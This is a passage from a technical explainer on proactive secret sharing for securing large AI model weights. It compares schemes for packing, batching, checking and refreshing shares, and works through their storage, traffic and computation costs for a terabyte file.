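Two shares reveal nothing about the secrets, because for every possible set of three secrets, exactly one pair of random numbers would produce those two shares. Three shares are too few to rebuild the secrets, but they reveal a relation between them. A thief with the shares 12, 8 and 14 can work out that ten times the first secret, minus five times the second, plus the third equals 9 modulo 17. Anyone who knows or guesses two of the secrets can then compute the third. The safe limit is therefore two stolen shares, even though rebuilding the secrets takes five.

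To refresh the shares, the servers add random polynomials that are zero at the three positions where the secrets are stored. They still send 42 values in total, but these refresh three secrets instead of one, so communication falls from 42 values per secret to 14. Each server also stores one number instead of three.

In return, the owner gives up some protection against lost shares. With one secret per polynomial and *t* = 2, three shares are enough to rebuild the secret, so the owner can lose four of the seven. With three secrets packed together, rebuilding them takes five shares, so the owner can lose only two. In general, packing *ℓ* secrets raises the number of shares needed from *t* + 1 to *t* + *ℓ*.

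False shares tighten the limit further. Baron and colleagues' scheme uses error correction instead of commitments. To find the right polynomial despite *t* false shares, it needs 2*t* shares beyond the *t* + *ℓ* that define the polynomial. A committee therefore needs at least *ℓ* + 3*t* servers, which is nine in the example. With seven servers, the method could correct only one false share, so the owner would have to use commitments or accept a lower *t*.

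Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux (2019), in *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities*, found a way to combine secrets with a smaller loss of fault tolerance. According to Falk and colleagues, batching *ℓ* secrets lowers the number of compromised servers the scheme can tolerate by only about √*ℓ*, so seven servers could hold four secrets with *t* = 4. But total traffic per secret grows as *n*³/*ℓ*, so a batch needs about *n* secrets to match the growth rate of Herzberg and colleagues' basic scheme.

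### Checking many sharings at once

If every server had to check every polynomial separately, packing would save much less communication. In Baron and colleagues' scheme, the servers instead mix many sharings and check the mixtures.

A small example uses four servers, *t* = 1, one secret per polynomial and arithmetic modulo 17. The servers hold shares 8, 11, 14 and 0 of the secret 5, which lie on the line 5 + 3*x*. They also hold shares 9, 11, 13 and 15 of a random number, 7. Each server doubles its share of the random number, subtracts its share of the secret and sends the result to server 1. Server 1 receives 10, 11, 12 and 13 and confirms that they lie on a line, 9 + *x*. It learns the number 9, which is 2·7 − 5, but can't work out the secret because it doesn't know the random number. If the third share of the secret had been 15 instead of 14, server 1 would have received 10, 11, 11 and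 13, which don't lie on a line, and raised an accusation.

A cheater could put errors in both sharings that cancel when the sharings are mixed. To prevent this, each of the other three servers checks a different mixture, such as three times the random share minus twice the secret share. Errors can cancel in one mixture but not in two, because both original sharings can be computed from any two mixtures, and if those two were valid, the originals would be too. At least three of the four servers therefore receive a faulty mixture, and at most one of those three is compromised.

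The multipliers for the mixtures form a hyper-invertible matrix. This is a table of numbers in which any square left after deleting rows and columns describes a calculation that can be reversed. One way to construct it is to treat the original sharings as points on a polynomial and the mixtures as further points on it. In the example, the sharing of the secret is at position 0, the random sharing is at position 1, and the mixtures are at positions 2 to 5 on the line through them.

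To check sharings in a batch, the servers mix *n* − 3*t* real sharings with *t* random ones and produce *n* mixtures, one for each server to check. The random sharings keep *t* compromised servers from learning anything about the secrets, even if they pool their mixtures. If any original sharing is faulty, at least 2*t* + 1 mixtures are faulty too, so at least *t* + 1 honest servers notice. With four servers, batching saves nothing because it takes four checks to verify a single real sharing.

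Every server sends one value for each mixture, for a total of *n*² values (counting the one each server keeps for itself). The next table gives the average for committees with *t* = *n*/5, using Baron and colleagues' rules for choosing *ℓ*, which has to be a power of two.

| Servers | *t* | Sharings checked together (*n* − 3*t*) | Secrets per polynomial (*ℓ*) | Values sent for the check (*n*²) | Values per secret | Batch size (multiples of) |
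|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2,500 | 31 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 8 | 10,000 | 31 | 10,240 |
| 200 | 40 | 80 | 16 | 40,000 | 31 | 81,920 |

Doubling the committee quadruples the traffic, but it also doubles both the number of sharings in a check and the number of secrets in each sharing, so the traffic per secret stays at 31 values. The full transfer requires more traffic because the servers also have to reshare their shares, generate the masks and send the new shares. These steps use the same two techniques, and Baron and colleagues show that their average traffic per secret is also constant.

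The protocol takes secrets in batches of 4*ℓ*²(*n* − 3*t*), shown in the last column. An owner with fewer secrets must fill the rest of the batch with random ones. Baron and colleagues claim the lowest possible communication per secret only as an average over many secrets, and leave reducing the communication for a single secret to future work.

Both techniques are needed to keep communication per secret constant. Packing about *n* secrets into each polynomial reduces the total per secret from *n*² to *n*, and processing about *n* polynomials together removes the remaining factor of *n*. This may explain another difference between the two published tables, which both include an earlier fixed-committee scheme from *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, 2013). Falk and colleagues' formula for it is *n*/*ℓ* per server, or about *n* in total when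 *ℓ* grows with *n*, whereas Baron and colleagues list it as constant. The formula seems to include the reduction from packing but not from joint processing.

### Why small committees gain little

A company protecting its model weights might use three to seven servers, and with so few, Baron and colleagues' scheme can do almost no batching. The number *n* − 3*t* limits how many sharings the servers can check together and, because of the error correction, how many secrets fit on one polynomial.

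| Servers | *t* | *n* − 3*t* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 |

The scheme cannot run with three servers and *t* = 1, or with the committee in the five-year example, which had seven servers and *t* = 3. With four servers and *t* = 1, or seven and *t* = 2, each batch contains one sharing of one secret, so there is no saving. The owner of seven servers could make the batches larger by lowering *t* to 1, but an attacker who compromised two servers in one epoch could then learn the secret.

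Baron and colleagues' other version, built from groups of servers, does not help here. Its underlying protocol requires *t* to be below *n*/16, so even *t* = 1 takes 17 groups.

A small committee has less need for batching. Five servers that use Herzberg and colleagues' refresh send 20 values per secret, plus commitments, while the joint check alone takes 31 values per secret in a committee of 50. Constant communication per secret means only that the amount stops rising as the committee grows. If the owner has commitments to catch false shares, packing alone still works with seven servers, as in the example with 14 values per secret, but it requires a lower *t* or leaves less room for lost shares.

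GoSSamer and the protocol by Bandarupalli and colleagues both tolerate the largest possible number of compromised servers on a network with unpredictable delays. At that limit *n* = 3*t* + 1, so *n* − 3*t* = 1, which rules out packing with this kind of error correction. Every new server then needs at least one value for each secret, so the lowest total such a protocol can achieve is *n* values per secret.

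### Talking to fewer servers

Falk and colleagues reduce communication without batching secrets, so their method works even for a single secret. They use an expander graph to choose each server's fixed set of neighbors. An expander graph is a sparse network in which any group of servers, up to a certain size, has more neighbors than members.

In the simplest of their protocols, the servers hold random numbers that add up to the secret. At each refresh, every server splits its number into random pieces and sends one piece to each neighbor. Each server then adds up the pieces it receives to get its new number. The total doesn't change, because every piece ends up in exactly one new number.

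An attacker can learn a server's number by breaking into that server, into all the neighbors that sent it pieces, or into all the neighbors that received pieces from it. The proof that the secret stays safe relies on a chain of honest servers from the first epoch to the last, in which each server sends a piece to the next. The expander graph guarantees that such a chain exists if the attacker compromises a small enough fraction of the servers in each epoch. If every number and piece along this chain were larger by 4, the secret would be larger by 4 too, but nothing the attacker can see would change. The same is true for any other amount, so the attacker can't rule out any secret.

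The number of neighbors depends on how many compromised servers the owner wants to withstand:

| Compromised in each epoch | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors needed | 6 | 9 | 14 | 22 | 36 | 64 | 129 |

A server in a committee of 1,000 could send 22 messages instead of 999 and still withstand the compromise of 400 others. Messaging even six neighbors would save nothing in a committee of seven, because those are all the other servers.

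This protocol protects only secrecy. One false or missing number changes the total, so a single compromised server can destroy the secret. Falk and colleagues' second protocol prevents corruption, but any one server can leak the secret because each holds all of it in readable form. Each server sends copies to its neighbors and adopts the version that most of its neighbors sent. Each server needs 88 neighbors for the protocol to withstand the compromise of even 10% of servers.

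Their third protocol combines the two by arranging the servers in a square grid. The servers in a row all hold the same number and act as copies of one participant in the first protocol. When they send pieces to another row, each recipient accepts the value that the majority of the copies agree on. An intruder on one server learns the number for the whole row and may send false data that affects its column. A committee of *n* servers has only √*n* rows and √*n* columns, so an attacker needs to compromise only about √*n* servers to threaten secrecy or correctness. By the formula in Falk and colleagues' table, a committee of 10,000 could withstand about 70 compromised servers, compared with 4,999 under Herzberg and colleagues' scheme.

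The copies in a row must also split their number in the same random way, or the majority vote would fail. They generate their random numbers from a common key, which neighboring rows help replace every epoch. Secrecy then depends on the strength of a cipher-like function and no longer holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. An honest server whose neighbors are mostly compromised may also end up with a false share. Falk and colleagues guarantee only that enough servers hold correct shares to rebuild the secret.

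An owner with thousands of machines and a single signing key might accept these limits in exchange for frequent refreshes. The scheme by Herzberg and colleagues tolerates more intruders and sends fewer messages when there are only a handful of well-guarded servers.

### Measured performance

Growth rates give little indication of how long a refresh takes, so several teams have built their protocols and timed them. In *Practical Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing*, Dryjanski (2008) implemented Schultz's protocol and tested it on a local network and on a network that imitated the delays between data centers across the United States. He found it practical for committees that tolerate one to seven compromised servers, which means 4 to 22 machines. Over that range, a quantity that grows as *n*⁴ increases about 900-fold.

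Bandarupalli and colleagues report that their protocol moved 100,000 secrets from one committee of 112 servers to another in under a minute, or at least 1,700 secrets per second. Its delay was 22.1 times shorter than that of the best earlier protocol. Like GoSSamer, it avoids the usual commitments, because earlier protocols needed so much computation that they were limited to a few dozen servers.

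Xing and colleagues ran GoSSamer on Amazon cloud servers in different locations. It took at least 67.7% less time than Yurek and colleagues' Long Live the Honey Badger. The gap was wider for transferring keys between committees of ten servers, where GoSSamer transferred 1,994 keys per second and Long Live the Honey Badger transferred 85.

GoSSamer's tests of the sharing step alone suggest that computation matters more than traffic at these sizes. Its sharing method took 95.6% less time (roughly 23 times as fast) than hbACSS, an older method that also sends about *n* values per secret but uses commitments that are slow to compute. It took 45.8% less time (less than twice as fast) than SS24, which needs little computation but sends about *n*² values per secret. The methods differ in other ways too, so these ratios are only a rough guide to the effects of computation and traffic, and a slower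 network would make traffic more important.

Feng and colleagues tested the largest committee, with 256 Amazon servers in 16 cities on five continents. Their protocol took about a minute, compared with 104 seconds for a simplified version of an older one. The test measured how long a new committee takes to generate a new key with the old committee's help, and transferring an existing secret would need additional steps. Yang and colleagues compared PlainDrop with Long Live the Honey Badger and another protocol, DyCAPS, on up to 100 servers.

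All these tests used far more servers or far less data than an owner of model weights would have. If Bandarupalli and colleagues' 100,000 secrets were each 32 bytes long, like a typical key, they would total 3.2 megabytes. A 1 TB weights file contains about 31 billion 32-byte blocks.

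## The cost of refreshing one large file

The servers can share and refresh each 32-byte block of a weights file as if it were a separate key. Batched protocols for small secrets therefore also work for a file, and its 31 billion blocks are more than enough to fill their largest batches. Batching mainly reduces the per-block overhead of steps such as checks and votes. The servers still have to send new random values for every block, and these values make up most of the traffic.

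The owner of a model has to refresh every block in every epoch, because an attacker can go on collecting shares of any block that the servers leave out. Someone who stored 31 billion unrelated keys could refresh the valuable ones more often and drop the expired ones. A few leaked blocks do less harm than a leaked key, since nobody can run a model from a small part of its weights. Losing data is worse for a model than for a set of keys, because the remaining keys are still usable, while a model with a large gap in its weights probably doesn't work at all.

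### Storage and traffic for 1 TB

Suppose seven servers hold the file with *t* = 3, as in the five-year example. Each share is as long as the file, so the seven shares take up 7 TB. In Herzberg and colleagues' refresh, every server sends each of the other six one value per block, which is 1 TB per recipient, 6 TB per sender and 42 TB in total. Subbiah and Blough (2005), in *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, also count the values each server keeps for itself, so their formula, *n*² times the length of a share, gives 49 TB.

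| Speed of each server's connection | Time to send 6 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 8 minutes |

These times assume that the connection carries data at full speed in both directions, since each server also receives 6 TB. With the fastest connection, the disks become the bottleneck. A server must read its old share and write the new one, which takes about 17 minutes on a drive that handles 2 GB per second. If all the senders work through the file in the same order, the server can add each incoming value to the matching block in memory and then discard the value, so it doesn't need space to store all 6 TB.

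Moving the file to a new committee of seven servers requires sending at least 28 TB with ordinary resharing, because four old servers each send 1 TB to every new one. If all seven old servers take part, so that the new ones can discard bad contributions without requesting replacements, the total is 49 TB.

When a server regularly sends 6 TB to refresh the shares, a stolen one-terabyte share leaving the network is harder to notice. The owner should therefore let the share servers connect only to one another, so that data going anywhere else raises an alarm.

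Keeping the update messages secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power would be much harder than sending them. It requires a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Smith describes an archive called LINCOS, which got such keys from a quantum network in Tokyo at 40 kilobytes per second. At that rate, one server would need almost five years to collect enough key for its 6 TB of outgoing messages. Brendel and Demirel's *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing* notes that people mostly exchange these keys on disks carried by couriers or in diplomatic pouches. Seven servers would need 21 disks of 2 TB for every refresh, one for each pair of servers, and an attacker could try to bribe any of the couriers.

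Brendel and Demirel's own scheme needs fewer secure connections. They group the servers into clusters, each with a "root" server that handles all communication with the other clusters. The roots add up values meant for the same recipient and pass on only the sum. If the seven servers sat at three sites, in groups of three, two and two, this would cut the traffic between sites from 32 TB to 14 TB. However, the roots must not see what they are adding, so the servers encrypt the values in a way that still allows addition. This makes the messages longer and requires a public-key operation for each value. A compromised root could also save the encrypted values and read them if someone later broke the encryption.

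### Why each share is as large as the file

Perfect secrecy requires each share to be at least as long as the secret, though the owner can shorten the shares by compressing the secret first. In the modulo-17 example, an attacker who holds server 1's share, 8, still considers all 17 secrets possible. Adding server 2's share would narrow these to one, so that share must have at least 17 possible values. If it had only four, at most four secrets would fit the stolen 8, and the attacker could already rule out at least 13.

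Whatever the threshold, each share of a 1 TB file must be at least 1 TB long. A thief with *t* shares must be unable to rule out any possible file, but one more share must identify the right one, so that share needs at least as many possible values as there are possible files. Smith calls the resulting storage cost a "glaring issue" for archives, which may hold exabytes. For a model, each server needs only one ordinary drive. Traffic matters more, because the owner pays for storage once but for 42 TB of messages at every refresh.

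Packed sharing gets around the limit by requiring more than *t* + 1 shares to rebuild the file:

| Blocks per polynomial | *t* | Shares needed | Shares the owner can lose | Stored in total | Sent per refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 TB | 42 TB |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 TB | 21 TB |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2.3 TB | 14 TB |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1.75 TB | 10.5 TB |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 TB | 14 TB |

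With two blocks per polynomial, a thief with four shares can't rebuild the file but learns an equation linking the two blocks in each pair, which is half the information in the file. If three compromised servers withhold their shares, only four shares remain, which is too few to rebuild the file in any of the packed versions with *t* = 3. An owner with a safe backup could accept that. Otherwise, packing at this committee size means lowering *t* to 2.

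Sharing a smaller file reduces traffic without weakening this protection. Using the 298 GB version of Mistral's Large 4 instead of the full 1.05 TB version would cut the traffic per refresh from about 44 TB to 12.5 TB. But the smaller version stores each number less precisely, and an owner who wanted to keep the original would have to protect it some other way.

### Refreshing the file in rotation

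Refreshing a large amount of data uses substantial resources and makes a system unavailable for a significant time, according to *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data*. An owner could instead divide the file into 30 sections of 33 GB and have the servers refresh one each day, so every section would still have an epoch of 30 days. Each server would send 200 GB a day, which takes less than three minutes at 10 Gbit/s, or an average of about 19 Mbit/s if spread over the whole day.

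Rotation changes what an attacker gains. Suppose someone breaks briefly into four servers, one after another, over 20 days and copies each server's whole share. If the servers refresh everything once a month, the attacker gets the entire file if the 20 days fall between two refreshes, and otherwise gets nothing. An attack that starts at a random time has a one in three chance of success. With rotation, the servers refresh 20 of the 30 sections during the attack, so the attacker always gets the other ten.

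The average loss is a third of the file in both cases, but rotation protects better against an attacker who knows the schedule. With a monthly refresh, this attacker could start just after a refresh and have the entire file 20 days later. Taking the entire file under rotation would require at least three such attacks at different points in the cycle.

This works only if each section has its own deadline. Suppose a server is down on day 12, so the refresh of section 12 fails. If the servers go on to section 13 and return to section 12 a month later, section 12's epoch lasts 60 days, and an attacker has twice as long to collect four shares of it. The servers should therefore record when they last refreshed each section and retry a failed refresh immediately.

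Each section also needs its own disk encryption key, so that a server can destroy the old key as soon as it has refreshed that section. The update messages for each section likewise need their own key, which the server destroys after the refresh. If one key decrypted the whole month's messages, an intruder who broke into a server on day 25 could undo the previous 24 days of refreshes to its share.

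Refreshing the file in sections creates more opportunities for failure. Monthly rotation with 30 sections means 1,800 refreshes in five years. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of making its section unrecoverable, the owner would have about a 16% chance of losing part of the file, compared with 0.6% for 60 refreshes of the whole file. The true difference is probably smaller, because a three-minute operation is less likely to coincide with a power failure than an 80-minute one. Still, an owner who chooses rotation needs a very reliable refresh or a good backup.

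### Checking a terabyte

The 42 TB covers only the update values. Unless the servers also check them, one compromised server can ruin the file by sending false ones.

Checking shares can take far more computation than creating them. In *An Approach for Fault Tolerant and Secure Data Storage*, Subbiah and Blough split 8 KB into five shares on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. This took 5 milliseconds with Shamir's scheme alone and 2.5 seconds with Feldman's commitments. Processing the data in larger blocks reduced the time with commitments to 0.7 seconds, but at that speed the computer would still have needed almost three years to share 1 TB. Encrypting 8 KB with AES took 0.2 milliseconds. Today's processors are much faster at all of this, but commitments still require far more arithmetic than encryption.

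The commitments are also large. In the implementation by Geihs and colleagues, each commitment is 256 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for a block. The researchers calculate that refreshing a 128 kB file on three servers with *t* = 1 requires 15 MB of broadcasts in Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, about 120 times the size of the file. Each server also has to compute more than 40,000 exponentiations (powers of very large numbers).

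Geihs and colleagues reduce both with vector commitments, in which one value fixes a whole list of blocks. In the earlier examples with powers modulo 103, server 3 committed to the slope 12 with the bases 8 and 9. To commit to a second slope, 5, at the same time, it uses a further base, 13. With the random number 5, the commitment to both slopes is

8¹² · 13⁵ · 9⁵ = 100 (mod 103).

Server 2 should receive twice each number, which modulo 17 gives 7 and 10 for the slopes and 10 for the random number. Working modulo 103, it computes 8⁷ · 13¹⁰ · 9¹⁰ = 9 and checks that this equals 100², which is also 9. A longer list needs more bases, but the commitment stays the same size and needs only one random number.

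With 128 blocks per commitment, the broadcasts for the 128 kB file fall from 15 MB to 120 kB, and each server's exponentiations fall from about 40,000 to 20,000. Putting more blocks in each commitment keeps shrinking the broadcasts, but it can at most halve the number of exponentiations. Committing to *L* blocks separately takes 2*L* exponentiations, because each block has its own random number, and committing to them together still takes *L* + 1.

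For a file of *F* bytes, the formula for the number of exponentiations per server in one refresh is

*F* / (32*L*) · (2*n* − *t*) · (*L* + 1),

with the first factor rounded up. For 1 TB on three servers with *t* = 1, this gives about 1.6 × 10¹¹. For seven servers with *t* = 3, it gives about 3.5 × 10¹¹, because each server makes three commitments for every list of blocks, checks seven, and also checks its stored share. If one exponentiation takes 70 microseconds, that is 280 days of work for one processor core, or nearly nine days for 32 cores.

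The broadcasts are easier to reduce. By Geihs and colleagues' formulas, each of the seven servers would broadcast 72 TB with a separate commitment for each block, 0.56 TB with 128 blocks per commitment, and 7 GB with 10,000 blocks per commitment. On an ordinary network, each server would have to send six copies of its broadcast. Geihs and colleagues measured lists of up to 128 blocks. Longer lists increase the data published in a dispute, because a server accused of sending one false value has to publish its values for the entire list.

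The exponentiation count includes every power as a separate calculation. Known methods can compute a product of many powers with considerably less work, and a server can check many commitments at once by combining them with random multipliers. A careful implementation could therefore take much less than nine days. Geihs and colleagues still call computation the remaining bottleneck.

### Checking with hashes

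Checks based on hash functions take less computation. One common method uses random mixtures, much like Baron and colleagues' checks for batches of small secrets. Suppose server 3 wants to send out the lines 12*x* and 5*x* as updates for two blocks. It also draws a third line, say 7*x*, only for the check. Modulo 17, the three values for server 2 are 7, 10 and 14. Server 3 commits to the values by broadcasting a hash of each recipient's set. The servers then compute the multipliers for the mixture from all the hashes, so server 3 couldn't have known them when it chose the values.

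If the multipliers are 3 and 2, server 3 publishes the mixture 7*x* + 3·12*x* + 2·5*x* = 53*x*, which is 2*x* modulo 17. Server 2 computes 14 + 3·7 + 2·10 = 55, which is 4 modulo 17 and matches 2*x* at *x* = 2. If server 3 had sent it 11 instead of 7, server 2 would have got 67, which is 16 modulo 17, and noticed the error. The line 7*x* keeps the published mixture from revealing anything about the two updates.

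A false value has about a one in 17 chance of going undetected here. With 32-byte numbers, the chance is negligible, which is a good reason to use blocks of that size instead of single bytes. One mixture can cover millions of blocks, so the published data is tiny. Each server's main work is hashing the 6 TB it sends and the 6 TB it receives. At 1 GB per second per core, this takes 32 cores about six minutes. The additional multiplications take much less computation than exponentiations.

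At the speed that Bandarupalli and colleagues measured for their hash-based protocol with committees of 112 servers, transferring 1 TB in 32-byte blocks would take up to 217 days. A committee of seven would take about two weeks if the time per secret grew in proportion to the number of servers, and less than a day if it grew with the square of that number. Larger batches would also spread fixed work, such as voting, over more data. The test wasn't designed for large files, so it doesn't show whether a terabyte would take hours or months. To finish in the 80 minutes that a 10 Gbit/s connection needs for a basic refresh, the protocol would have to run about 3,900 times as fast as it did in the test.

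Subbiah and Blough avoid commitments by storing copies. They split the data into random pieces that give the original when combined with XOR, which adds bits without carrying, and store each piece on several servers. If up to *b* servers may return false data, a reader collects 2*b* + 1 copies of a piece and accepts the version that appears at least *b* + 1 times. Splitting 8 KB into five pieces took 0.3 milliseconds on the same Pentium 4, not much longer than encrypting it.

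The disadvantage is that the pieces take up a lot of storage. One method, by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, creates a piece for every set of *t* servers and gives it to all the servers outside that set, so any *t* servers lack at least one piece. With seven servers and *t* = 2, there are 21 pieces, each on five servers. Each server holds 15 pieces, so a 1 TB file takes up 15 TB on each server and 105 TB in total. Subbiah and Blough instead arrange the servers in a grid, and the owner can change its dimensions to balance storage against other overheads.

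The grid method has come closest to handling a file the size of a large model. *Efficient Proactive Security for Sensitive Data Storage* (Subbiah, 2007) reports experiments in which it could secure several hundred gigabytes. A 1 TB file is only a few times larger, and computers have become much faster since 2007. Even so, in 2024 Smith knew of no secure archive that had implemented proactive secret sharing.

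### Refreshing from short seeds

Servers that share a 32-byte seed don't have to send each other terabytes of random-looking numbers. Each server can use a cipher to expand the seed into the same values, which nobody without the seed can distinguish from random ones.

In *Practical Share Renewal for Large Amounts of Data*, Subbiah and Blough tried to save even more by using one set of random values for all the data. The servers keep an additional secret that nobody knows. At each refresh, they create new shares of this secret and add them to the shares of every stored item. They count the refreshes and remove the additional secret when someone reads an item. Refresh traffic is the same for one item as for billions, and Subbiah and Blough write that "there is no loss of security".

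Refreshing every block of a weights file with the same random values can reveal the differences between blocks. Suppose two blocks contain 5 and 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The three servers hold the shares 8, 11 and 14 of the 5, and the shares 9, 11 and 13 of the 7. They refresh both blocks by adding the same values, 6, 12 and 1, so the new shares are 14, 6 and 15 for the 5, and 15, 6 and 14 for the 7. An attacker steals server 1's old shares, 8 and 9, and server 2's new ones, 6 and 6. The differences between the two blocks' shares are 1 at server 1 and 0 at server 2. The refresh did not change these differences because both blocks received the same update, so the attacker can combine them to get 2·1 − 0 = 2, which is the difference between the blocks, 7 − 5.

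The additional secret doesn't help because it also cancels in the subtraction. An attacker who collects enough differences can work out how each block differs from the others. Knowing one block, such as part of a standard file header, then reveals the whole file. Each block therefore needs its own update values, which the servers can safely generate from a seed.

With three servers and *t* = 1, a single seed is enough. All three servers know it and use it to compute a different slope for each block. If the slope for a block is 6, server 1 adds 6, server 2 adds 12 and server 3 adds 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The result is the same as in the original refresh example, but the servers send no update values over the network. An intruder on one server during the refresh learns the seed and therefore every slope. This is no worse than in an ordinary refresh with *t* = 1, where a single update value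 already reveals the whole line.

For larger *t*, one common seed would be unsafe, because an intruder on a single server could learn what only *t* intruders should. The solution uses the same arrangement as the 21 pieces above, with a seed in place of each piece. With seven servers and *t* = 3, the servers create one seed for every pair of servers and give it to the five servers outside the pair. For each block, the seed of servers *a* and *b* produces a random number *r* and the polynomial

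*r* · *x* · (*x* − *a*) · (*x* − *b*).

This polynomial is zero at *x* = 0, so adding it doesn't change the secret. It is also zero at servers *a* and *b*, so they don't need the seed. Each server evaluates the polynomials for the 15 seeds it knows at its own position and adds the sum to its share.

Suppose intruders are on servers 1 and 2 during the refresh. They know every seed except the one for that pair, so one random number per block remains hidden from them. An ordinary refresh hides as much from two intruders. Three intruders would know all the seeds, just as they would learn the whole update polynomial in an ordinary refresh.

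To create a seed, each of its five holders sends a random number to the other four, and each holder adds up the five numbers. For the 21 seeds, this takes 420 messages totaling about 13 kilobytes, compared with 42 TB for the ordinary refresh. The holders then compare hashes of the seed to make sure that nobody sent different numbers to different holders. There are no update values to check, so the servers also avoid most of the checking work. Each server must still generate 15 TB of random-looking values, which would take 16 cores about three minutes at 5 GB per second per core. Reading and writing the share on the 2 GB per second drive would take longer. The number of seeds grows quickly with committee size, to about 75,000 for 22 servers with *t* = 7, so the method suits a small committee best.

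The idea comes from Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Yuval Ishai, who introduced pseudorandom secret sharing in 2005 to generate shares of random numbers without communication. Using it for a refresh means the file is no longer secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose an attacker steals three shares before the refresh and three others afterwards. If the updates were truly random, every possible file would still fit the stolen shares. But the 21 seeds take up only 672 bytes, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible updates. An attacker who could try every combination of seeds would get nonsense from almost all of them, and could recognize the one that gives a working model.

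No computer could carry out that search, so in practice the attacker would have to break the cipher. An ordinary refresh that sends encrypted update messages also depends on a cipher, so the owner gives up little security by using seeds. An attacker can more easily store the recorded messages for decades, since they take up 13 kilobytes instead of 42 TB, but they are also short enough to encrypt with one-time pads. Even the quantum network that limited LINCOS could supply enough key for all of them in about a third of a second. The servers must erase the seeds after the refresh, as they would update messages.

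A server that replaces a lost or compromised one can't generate its share from seeds. It has no existing share to update, and the other shares already determine what its share must be. The share is a terabyte of data that depends on the weights, so the other servers have to send the data for it. In Herzberg and colleagues' recovery method, four helpers each send a disguised share, for a total of 4 TB, which takes 53 minutes to receive at 10 Gbit/s. The helpers can generate the disguises from seeds, but they still have to send the disguised shares.

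When the whole committee changes, each old server can choose its polynomials so that the values for three of the new servers come from seeds, and send full data only to the other four. With four old servers taking part, this reduces the transfer from 28 TB to 16 TB. Seeds can't replace the full data for a fourth new server, because any four of the new shares must be enough to rebuild the file, and four seeds are too small to contain a terabyte of weights.

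### Dispersing a file among the servers

Some recent work starts instead with efficient storage that offers no secrecy. *Asynchronous Dynamic Committee Proactive Secret Sharing for Large Data* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses large files on networks where messages may arrive late. According to co-author Tianyi Zhang's thesis, *Secure and Usable Decentralized Storage* (2025), earlier DPSS protocols need O(*n*³*ℓ* + *λn*³) communication to refresh a file of length *ℓ*. The security parameter *λ* is roughly the length of a key or hash, for example 32 bytes.

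For a short key, *ℓ* and *λ* are about the same size and both terms matter, but for a terabyte file only the term containing *ℓ* does. With seven servers, *n*³*ℓ* is 343 TB and *λn*³ is 11 KB. These figures omit constant factors, so they don't predict the actual traffic. A protocol for large files should therefore reduce the factor multiplying *ℓ*, even if this makes the other term larger.

Zhang does this with dynamic-committee proactive information dispersal. Information dispersal encodes a file in pieces so that a certain number of them can rebuild it. It resembles packed sharing without the random numbers. For example, the blocks 5 and 7 can form the line 5 + 7*x*, which gives three servers the values 12, 2 and 9 modulo 17. Any two servers can rebuild both blocks, and each server stores one number for every two blocks. With seven servers, any three of which can rebuild the file, each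 piece of a 1 TB file is a third of a terabyte.

The pieces are not secret. The piece 12 reveals the sum of the two blocks, so anyone who has it and one block can compute the other. But because there is no secret to protect, the servers don't have to replace old pieces with new random ones. An old server could pass its piece to a new one, whereas in resharing every old server must send data to every new server. Zhang's dispersal protocols reduce the communication to O(*ℓ* + *λn*²), so the part that depends on the file no longer grows with the number of servers.

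Zhang then adds secrecy with a general method that turns a dispersal protocol into DPSS while keeping its efficiency. Zhang describes the result as the first DPSS scheme optimized for large-scale data. In experiments, it clearly outperformed the best earlier methods, but its advantage over newer batched protocols should be smaller. Communication in Bandarupalli and colleagues' protocol grows only in proportion to *n* for each secret, or *nℓ* for a whole file. In a committee of seven, going from *nℓ* to *ℓ* reduces communication by at most a factor of about seven, unless the constants differ greatly.

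Limiting traffic to this order also rules out the information-theoretic secrecy of Shamir's scheme, because the *n* members of a new committee would each have to receive a share as long as the file, at least *nℓ* in total. The usual way to keep dispersed data secret is to encrypt the file, spread the ciphertext among the servers and secret-share only the key. Secrecy then depends on the encryption, and the servers have to refresh only the shares of a 32-byte key, not the terabyte of ciphertext.

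## Sharing an encryption key instead of the weights

An owner who encrypts the weights can keep the encrypted file on ordinary storage and only has to keep a 32-byte key secret. The servers can refresh their shares of the key almost instantly. This takes far fewer resources than sharing a terabyte of weights, but it makes slow theft easier, because a stolen copy of the encrypted file stays useful for as long as anyone might obtain the key. A stolen share of the weights would go out of date at the next refresh.

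### Encrypting, dispersing and sharing

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) presented secret sharing as a way to manage keys. Shamir wrote that encryption can protect data, but protecting the key requires a different method, because encrypting it just creates another key to protect.

The storage method is information dispersal, from Michael Rabin's *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989). If any *m* pieces can rebuild the file, each piece is 1/*m* of the file's length. When a 1 TB file is spread across seven servers and any four pieces can rebuild it, each piece is 250 GB and all seven take up 1.75 TB. The owner can lose any three pieces and still recover the file. Surviving three losses with full copies would take four copies, or 4 TB.

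Krawczyk (1994), in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, combined dispersal with encryption and Shamir's scheme:

1. The dealer draws a random key and encrypts the file with it.
2. The dealer disperses the encrypted file, so that each server gets one piece.
3. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme and privately sends each server one share of it.

Suppose the file consists of the blocks 5 and 7, and any two of three servers should be able to rebuild it. The key is 6, and a cipher expands it into the numbers 9 and 4. Working modulo 17, the dealer adds these to the blocks and gets 14 and 11. The servers receive the pieces 8, 2 and 13 from the line 14 + 11*x*, and the key shares 8, 10 and 12 from the line 6 + 2*x*.

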